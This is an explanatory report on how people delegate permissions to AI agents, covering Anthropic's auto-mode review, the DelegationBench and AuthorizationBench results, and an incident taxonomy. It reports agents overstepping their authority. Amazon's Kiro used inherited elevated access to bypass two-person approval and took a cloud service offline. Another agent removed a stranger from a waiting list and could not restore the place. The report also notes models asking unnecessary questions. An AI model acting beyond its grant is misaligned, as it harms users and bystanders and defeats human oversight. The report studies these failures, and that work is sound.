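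In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Rules broad enough to let commands skip this review are suspended until the user leaves auto mode. The software returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. As with tacit renewal in the EU, the delegation now continues if the user does nothing. Figures on automatic approval since then are weaker evidence of what users want, because many users never chose it.

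### Agents that judge cautiously and act boldly

The breadth of a grant matters less if the agent asks whenever it is unsure, as an agent should in the simplest version of the off-switch game. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten AI models do this. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 matched pairs of scenarios, only one feature is meant to differ, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

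Every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take an action when the user hadn't asked for it. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, although some of the cases compared also differed in other ways. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The Virginia Tech students had objected most to an email that was both visible and irreversible, so the models may not be accounting for something users care about.

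Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate fell from 40% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the tasks, for example, the models had to work out the action themselves, and the instructions never mentioned permission.

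When the rules were explicit, three of the models applied them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, and in their few mistakes with rules in ordinary language, they asked unnecessary questions. Together with Yan's experiment, this suggests that written grants fail mainly because people leave things out, and less because models disobey them. The scenarios were short and artificial, though, and a long job gives an agent many more chances to misapply a rule.

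Pochampally also compared the models' judgments with the majority view of three computer science students. Depending on the model, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. But all three students agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so another group might have judged the scenarios differently.

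AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally describes as the closest comparison, measures only whether agents exceed their authority. Its 286 tasks draw on 44 real cases of this. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first.

### What the failure counts measure

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 failures from two public databases of AI incidents into 12 overlapping types. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, an agent did more than the user understood they had allowed, for instance by treating a request for information as permission to act. A separate type, "overextension of delegated authority", covers 44 incidents in which permissions gradually spread beyond their original purpose.

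In one incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix. The access let Kiro bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes, and Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The access was appropriate for the engineer, but nobody had decided that an AI agent should have it.

Of the 44 incidents, 28 involved agents working with high autonomy. That is 11.6% of all high-autonomy incidents, compared with 3.5% of low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, including about whether autonomy makes permissions spread. The databases contain failures that somebody noticed and reported publicly, and an AI agent that takes down a cloud service is more newsworthy than one that keeps access to an old folder.

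The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all. Even a complete list couldn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many grants people made without incident.

### More delegation, or too much

The usage figures show that people delegate more to AI agents as they gain experience, but not that they delegate too much. Anthropic argues that people delegate less than the models could handle. It points out that a model is estimated to be able to complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure measures how hard a task is for a person and the second measures how long the software runs, so the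 gap doesn't show how much more people should delegate.

The experiment with the planted command comes closer to showing over-delegation, because almost nobody would want to approve a clearly dangerous command. But users who stop reviewing aren't necessarily delegating too much. Suppose a review takes five seconds and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. For someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, reviewing is worthwhile only if each dangerous action would destroy more than about 100 hours of work. For someone who caught them all in the same five seconds, the threshold would be about 14 hours. Inattentive users may therefore be right to stop reviewing, although they might do better still with fewer requests and more attention to each. To tell whether they delegate too much, a researcher would need to know how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary use and how much damage they do.

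Researchers could take a random sample of the actions that agents carried out under standing permissions, show users what was known at the time, and ask whether they would have approved each action and what undoing it would be worth to them. They would also need to sample the occasions when an agent stopped to ask and the user would rather it had continued. Otherwise they could detect too much delegation but not too little.

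Testing whether grants last too long requires an experiment that varies their expiry dates. Suppose a company randomly assigns users grants that expire every month or every three months, and each renewal takes ten minutes of proper review. Renewals then take two hours a year for monthly grants and 40 minutes for quarterly ones. If fixing unwanted actions takes six hours a year under monthly grants and nine under quarterly ones, the totals are 8 hours and 9 hours 40 minutes. Users who chose quarterly grants would then be delegating for too long, judged by the time it takes them. If fixing unwanted actions took only seven hours under quarterly grants, the total would be 7 hours 40 minutes, and the longer grant would be better.

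Judging the same grants by society's welfare would also require counting harm to people other than the user. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what it could do in a booking system, and then couldn't restore the stranger's place. The agent's user lost nothing, so a survey of users would not have counted this harm.
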